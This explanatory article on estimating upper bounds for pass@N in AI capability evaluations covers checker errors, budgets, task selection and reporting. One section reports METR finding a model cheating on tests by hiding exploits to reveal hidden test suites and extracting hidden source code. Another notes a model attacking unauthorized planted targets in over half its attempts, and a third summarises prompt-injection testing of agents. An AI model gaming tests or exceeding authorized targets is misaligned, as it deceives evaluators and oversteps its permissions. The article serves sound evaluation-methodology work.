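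The more attempts a task takes before one passes, the more likely that pass is to be false, because a late pass suggests a low success rate. If the true success rate is p and the checker passes a wrong attempt with probability e, the share of passes that are false is (1 - p)e / (p + (1 - p)e). With e = 0.1%, this is 0.9% for a task with p = 10% and 50% for a task with p = 0.1%. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern when they grouped mathematics problems by the number of attempts needed before some answers passed the automatic check. Human reviewers judged 28% of the passing solutions false when two attempts had been enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models acting as judges found far fewer false solutions, at most 24% even in the last group.

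The simplest way to measure e is to check attempts that can't be right. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, scored images against prompts for different images. One checker passed 1 of 3,200 mismatched pairs. At that rate, an impossible prompt would have an apparent pass@256 of 7.7%, or 31.6% at the rate's 95% upper bound. A second checker passed none of 2,108 pairs, but at its 95% upper bound the apparent pass@256 could still be as high as 30.5%. This test also doesn't measure errors on near misses, which a checker is more likely to pass than an image of something else.

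The same study recalculated its results, counting a task as solved only if at least two of the N attempts passed, so that a single false pass wasn't enough. Each value of N at which one model overtook another changed by at most a factor of two. This is a good robustness check for comparing models, but it is unsuitable for an upper bound, because a user who needs one success won't wait for a second.

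Users' checkers are imperfect too, which limits what they gain from many attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a user who samples N outputs and submits one that the checker accepts. The chance that it is correct equals the chance that the checker accepts anything, multiplied by the share of accepted outputs that are correct. If p and the false-pass rate are both 0.1% and the checker accepts every correct output, the user succeeds 9.1% of the time with 100 attempts, close to the pass@100 of 9.5%. With 1,000 attempts, the user succeeds 43% of the time, while pass@1000 is 63%. Even with unlimited attempts, the user's success rate never exceeds about 50%, because about half of the outputs the checker accepts are wrong. A developer could use this to argue for a tighter upper bound on what users can achieve, but would need evidence that users have no better checker.

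### Checkers that fail successes

False negatives make an upper bound too low, and they look the same in the sample as real failures. Suppose the checker recognizes only 60% of correct outputs. After 100 recorded failures, the 3.0% bound applies only to successes that the checker would recognize. The bound on true successes is 4.9%, and the bound on pass@10 rises from 25.9% to 39.6%. The error is worse if the checker rejects every correct solution to certain tasks, for example because a test expects one exact file name, since more attempts at those tasks then add no information about the true success rate.

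An evaluator can audit a sample of the recorded failures by hand, but this is inefficient. If the evaluator audits 50 of 100 failures and all 50 are genuine, the audit alone supports a bound of 5.8% on p, the same as 50 attempts with a perfect checker. Running the checker on outputs known to be correct works better. If it accepts 50 out of 50, and the evaluator splits the 5% error allowance between uncertainty about the checker and uncertainty from the attempts, the bound on p after 100 recorded failures is 3.9%. These outputs have to resemble those the model might produce, since a checker can accept every textbook answer and still reject an unusual one.

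Running the same checker repeatedly is a poor substitute for independent checks. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. On a benchmark for checking answers, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten to twenty would raise the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123. A majority vote removes random error but leaves consistent mistakes about a particular output, which a different kind of checker, such as a human expert, is more likely to find.

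### Attempts that cheat

A model can also pass the checker without doing the task. METR (2026), an organization that tests frontier models, found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

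| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

Changing the scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the interval under the standard rule spans a factor of eight. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

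As with a time horizon, computing any bound requires choosing how to score cheating. Suppose that in the running example, where the model solved 12 of 100 tasks, it passed five others only by cheating. If the evaluator scores those five as failures, the upper bound on pass@10 is 18.7%. Dropping them gives about 20%, and counting them as solved gives about 24%.

Scoring cheating attempts as failures is reasonable for a leaderboard, since it denies credit for the exploit. It is unsafe for an upper bound, because an honest attempt in place of the cheating one might have succeeded. Dropping cheating attempts can discard too much data. In METR's case, it removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate rested on what remained. Of these three options, only counting cheating attempts as successes gives a bound that holds whatever the honest attempts would have done. If the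 claim concerns hacking, the exploit may itself be evidence of the capability.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. METR notes that the evaluation's prompts and a task's exact wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rerun with new instructions changes the setup as well as the scoring.

### A different setup or a larger budget

Because p describes the whole setup, a better prompt or a new tool can make an existing bound too low. Singh and Singh list such changes among the limits of their analysis.

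The best setup can also depend on the number of attempts, as the best sampling temperature did for Codex. The study of image generators found the same for guidance, a setting that pushes the output closer to the prompt. Strong guidance usually helped with few attempts, but its advantage narrowed and often reversed as the number grew. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, weak guidance left fewer prompts without any success. Fast versions of the image models, trained to imitate a slower original, often lost their lead in the same way. On one benchmark the fast version was ahead at first, but the original overtook it at eight attempts and led by 15.6 percentage points at 256. An evaluator who tunes the setup on single attempts may therefore get a bound that is too low for a user who tunes it for hundreds.

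Further training has a similar effect. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* measures the change in pass@256 between a base model and its trained version, because training can raise pass@1 while reducing the number of problems the model can ever solve. A bound for the trained version therefore doesn't cover the base model, which matters if users can access both.

Limits on tokens, time or money are most likely to cut off attempts at hard tasks, which determine pass@N at large N. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that incorrect outputs were longer than correct ones in every workload it examined, and that tasks with lower pass rates produced longer outputs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the $300 limit would have excluded three of GPT-6 Astra's proofs.

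The share of failures that ended at the limit indicates how much a bound on p depends on that limit. Suppose all 100 attempts failed and 40 of them ended at the limit. The 3.0% bound on p still holds for users with the same limit, but for users with a larger one, the 40 outcomes are unknown. Dropping them would leave 60 failures and a bound of 4.9%, which is invalid because the dropped attempts may be the ones that would have succeeded. If all 40 could have succeeded with more time, the bound is about 49%. An evaluator can continue the unfinished attempts with a larger limit or state the limit as part of the claim.

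### Tasks that don't match the claim

Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different sampling model.

The size of the possible error is easy to calculate if the evaluator can say what is missing. Let b be the upper bound on pass@N for the kinds of task in the sample, and w the share of the claim's population made up of other kinds. The model might solve every one of the missing tasks, so the bound for the whole population is

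(1 - w)b + w.

If b is 10% and the benchmark leaves out kinds of tasks that make up a fifth of real tasks, the bound for all real tasks is 28%. The same adjustment applies to benchmarks that keep only tasks an earlier model failed. If the discarded tasks made up 60% of the original population, a 10% bound on the rest becomes 64% for the whole. The 10% bound is still correct for the tasks that were kept, but it has to be reported as applying only to them.

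Even a benchmark of the right kind can have too few tasks at the relevant difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If a model failed all five in N attempts each, its pass@N on tasks of that length could still be as high as 45%, however many shorter tasks the suite contains.

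Benchmark tasks that leaked into the training data usually make an upper bound too high for new tasks, because a model succeeds more often when it has memorized the solution. The upper bound still holds for new tasks, but a lower bound, or a claim that a new model has improved, can be badly wrong. Evaluators can look for leaks by writing new tasks of the same kind and comparing success rates. A large drop suggests a leak, although the new tasks may just be harder.

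The people who write the tasks can also introduce selection bias. Experts who design proxies for a dangerous activity choose steps that they find difficult, which may not be the steps that are difficult for a model. The best protection is to draw tasks at random from a broad list made before anyone has seen the model's results. Without such a list, the bound applies only to the tasks in the benchmark, and extending it to real use depends on the experts' judgement.

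## Reporting a bound and checking one that someone else reports

A claim that a model's pass@100 is at most 40% could rest on 100 attempts at every task, or on ten attempts and a guess about the unsolved tasks. Readers can tell which only if the evaluator publishes the sample and the assumptions along with the percentage. For the running example, with the same successes as in the beta-binomial fit, the necessary information fits in a short table:

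| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Target | average pass@N over the population from which the evaluator drew the tasks at random |
| Tasks, m | 100 |
| Attempts per task, n | 10, each with a new seed and a fresh environment |
| Attempts in the claim, N | 10, 100 and 1,000 |
| Count histogram | 88 tasks with no success, 9 with one, 2 with two, 1 with three |
| Setup | model version, prompt, tools, and limits on tokens and time |
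| Checker | a test suite, assumed to accept every correct solution |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided, with the method chosen before the run |
| Assumptions | independent tasks; for N above 10, also independent attempts |

The evaluator has to state the bound's target because a bound on the average doesn't cover the easiest task. In this example the model has already solved 12 tasks, so the evaluator can't claim that it is unable to do any of the tasks.

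The histogram takes one line and lets a reader redo the calculations. With only m and the 12% score, a reader could compute the exact bound on pass@10, but couldn't fit a beta distribution or use the number of single successes. Counts for each task are more useful still. Milletarì and Kundu published how many tasks improved and how many got worse after fine-tuning. The observed rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, although the mean rose in every scenario. Some of those falls are noise, and a reader needs the counts for each task to judge whether a fall is noise.

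### Three kinds of figure

Singh and Singh propose a reporting standard that separates three kinds of figure:

1. Direct estimates, for N up to n.
2. Bounds for N above n that hold for any difficulty distribution. The evaluator reports either the identified interval or a confidence region based on the actual sample, together with the exact target and sampling design.
3. Forecasts that depend on a model of difficulty. The evaluator labels them as conditional on the model and reports how well it predicted held-out attempts.

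They accept that forecasts from a power law or a beta-binomial model can be useful, especially when the model has predicted results at a larger number of attempts. They argue that the evidence for a forecast is the model's record of prediction.

They describe a forecast as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the answer depends on an assumption. A single beta forecast is only part of that check because it shows the result of one assumption. An evaluator can do better by adding a forecast from a second difficulty distribution that fits the histogram about as well.

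Singh and Singh also ask evaluators to state whether a confidence interval is meant to contain the true pass@N or the whole identified interval. For a one-sided upper bound, covering the top of the identified interval is the cautious choice, because the true value may lie anywhere in that interval.

### A complete report for the running example

| | Direct estimate | 95% upper bound, any spread of difficulty | Beta-binomial forecast | 95% upper limit if the beta model is right |
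|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@10 | 12% | 18.7% | 12% | not needed |
| pass@100 | none | 87% | 40% | 67% |
| pass@1000 | none | about 100% | 66% | 96% |

A careful evaluator could then write one statement for each line:

- With 95% confidence, the model would solve at most 18.7% of tasks of this kind within ten attempts. It solved 12% of the sample.
- With 95% confidence, the model would solve at most 87% of these tasks within 100 attempts. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the best estimate is 40% and the upper limit is 67%.
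- The sample sets no useful upper limit on pass@1000. A beta distribution fitted to ten attempts per task gives a forecast of 66%, which nobody has tested at that number of attempts.

The 87% limit belongs in the headline, since the 67% limit is valid only if the model is correct. If a safety argument required pass@100 to be below 50%, neither limit would support it, although the 40% forecast might appear to. The evaluator would have to run more attempts per task.

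The number of single successes would not have helped here. With nine of them, the bound based on that number is also about 87%.

### What developers and evaluators publish now

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, uses different values of N for different tests. On capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge and reported pass@12. On a set of known web vulnerabilities, it reported pass@1 over three attempts, partly because repeated attempts can alert a defender. In its cyber range, a simulated network with 11 attack scenarios, a scenario counts as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The addendum does not describe an interval method for any of these results.

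The pass@12 figure is a direct estimate, because each challenge had 16 attempts. However, OpenAI computed it "over the best set of rollouts" without defining the phrase. If it means the best 12 of the 16 attempts at each challenge, the figure is really pass@16, because the best 12 include a success whenever any attempt succeeded. A challenge with one success in 16 would count as 1, whereas the unbiased estimate of pass@12 is 0.75. If it means the best of several setups, picking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to raise the result. Overestimating pass@12 is safe when the aim is an upper bound, but it makes the result harder to compare with another developer's.

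GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the 11 range scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, the one-sided 95% lower and upper limits on pass@16 would be 44% and 92%. The data give no useful upper limit on pass@100.

The pass and fail labels are also weak evidence of a model's success rate on an individual scenario. A failed scenario is consistent with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt, and at that rate five attempts would include at least one success 61% of the time. A passed scenario is consistent with a rate as low as 0.3%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model, passed two scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed. This is weak evidence of a decline, because two models that both succeed on 4.2% of attempts would get different labels on half of all scenarios.

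OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High cyber capability, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities. Whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded is poor evidence about consistency, because a scenario solved once gets the same label as one solved 16 times. The number of successes in each scenario would have provided evidence about both consistency and pass@16.

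By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag test because models scored too close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the security company Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages or files to redirect an agent. Here pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds, so an upper bound on it is a claim about robustness. Averaged over harmful behaviours, the estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

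A third set of figures comes from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's numbers, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The corresponding figures for Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%.

If attempts are independent, these published figures imply that pass@N at ten times as many attempts lies in the following ranges. The ranges treat the published percentages as exact, so a confidence bound would be wider.

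| Result | Published pass@N | Range at ten times N |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range, GPT-5.2-Codex | 72.7% at N = 16 | 73% to 100% |
| Prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% at N = 15 | 8.5% to 59% |
| Prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% at N = 15 | 27% to 96% |
| SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.7% at N = 4 | 69% to 99.5% |

The ranges for the two models in the prompt-injection test overlap. Astra was clearly ahead at 15 attempts, and a reversal at 150 seems unlikely, but the figures don't exclude one. The test used 1,810 curated attacks, so the ranges apply only to attackers who draw from a similar pool, not to those who invent a better attack. For a confidence bound, m would be the number of behaviours, since the average is over behaviours, not attacks.

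The SRE-Bench upper limit uses both published points. Between the first attempt and the fourth, Sol's unsolved share fell from 44.1% to 31.3%, so each attempt left about 89% of the remaining tasks unsolved on average. Later attempts leave at least as large a fraction. After ten attempts, at least 31.3% × 0.892^6, or 15.8%, would still be unsolved, so pass@10 is at most about 84%, compared with a ceiling of 94.5% from pass@4 alone. Publishing two points on the curve therefore gives readers a better bound, and publishing the histogram would give them more information.

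Some scores combine several attempts in ways that are neither pass@N nor an average. ExploitBench contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model earns up to 16 flags on each for progress towards running its own code. OpenAI made five attempts per vulnerability and counted the distinct flags earned in any of them, with full credit if one attempt fully exploited the vulnerability. If two attempts each earn four flags with no overlap, they score 50% together, though each would score 25% alone. The total is never lower than the share of vulnerabilities that the model fully exploited in five attempts, so it is an upper estimate of that share. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of these vulnerabilities in training. On vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, noze gives a score of 39.0%.

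### Published claims of absence

Evaluators often report that a model solved nothing. OpenAI's addendum reports that GPT-5.2-Codex solved no challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular built to test multi-stage attacks. The addendum gives neither the number of challenges nor the number of attempts, so a reader can't compute a bound.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar claim about FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. Neither Astra nor Sol solved an Elite challenge, the hardest category. The bound depends on the number of challenges and the number of attempts at each. For example, 50 failures across ten challenges with five attempts each would limit the average pass@10 to 45%. The chance of solving at least one of the ten challenges with ten attempts at each could still be above 99%. The bound would hold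 only if Irregular assigned the difficulty categories before seeing the results.

OpenAI interprets one of the zeros in its Astra card more carefully. It planted tempting but unauthorized targets in very hard hacking tasks. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this zero doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary, because the test covers only two planted services. That caveat is about generalizing beyond the test. With the number of attempts, a reader could also use the rule of three to put an upper bound on Astra's attack rate within the test.

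### Checks for a reader

Start by comparing N with n. If N is larger, or the evaluator doesn't give n, treat the figure as an extrapolation.

Any forecast should lie between the observed pass@n and the equal-difficulty ceiling, which are 12% and 72% for pass@100 in the running example. A forecast outside this range conflicts with the estimate from the sample, so either the fit is wrong or the attempts were not independent. A 95% upper bound can exceed 72% because it also allows for an unlucky sample.

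The interval for a claim about a population of tasks should account for the choice of tasks. When N equals n, the standard error for m tasks is at least roughly the square root of q(1 - q)/m, where q is the observed pass@n. This is 13 percentage points for the 11 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range. If a published error bar is much smaller, the evaluator probably resampled attempts while keeping the tasks fixed, or treated all attempts as independent.

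The next step is to consider what happens if some of the unsolved tasks have success rates above zero but below 1/n. The table shows two 100-task benchmarks that would both produce results close to those in the running example.

| | 30 tasks at 5%, 70 impossible | 20 tasks at 5%, 80 at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number solved in ten attempts | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| Expected number with exactly one success | 9.5 | 10.1 |
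| pass@100 | 30% | 51% |
| pass@1000 | 30% | 99% |

The observed histogram is only about 1.5 times as likely under the first benchmark as under the second, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either. The beta forecasts of 40% and 66% lie between the two benchmarks' values. If a safety argument holds for the first benchmark and fails for the second, ten attempts per task are not enough to support it.

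Models can also solve some apparently impossible tasks when given a larger budget. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only with increased budgets.

The last thing to check is whether the evaluator tested the forecast on held-out attempts, and how far that test extrapolated. A beta distribution has two parameters, so fitting one takes at least two attempts per task. With ten attempts per task, a test can extrapolate by at most a factor of five, from two attempts to ten, while a forecast of pass@1000 from all ten extrapolates by a factor of 100. A test from five attempts to ten is easier to pass, and it is noisy. In the running example, the model would have solved only about seven tasks in the first five attempts, so the test would detect only large errors.

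*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* used a much stronger test, comparing forecasts with 10,000 actual attempts per problem. An evaluator who can't run that many attempts on a whole benchmark could run 1,000 on a random subset of tasks, chosen before seeing results, and compare the forecast of pass@1000 with the share of those tasks solved. The number solved would also give an exact bound on pass@1000.
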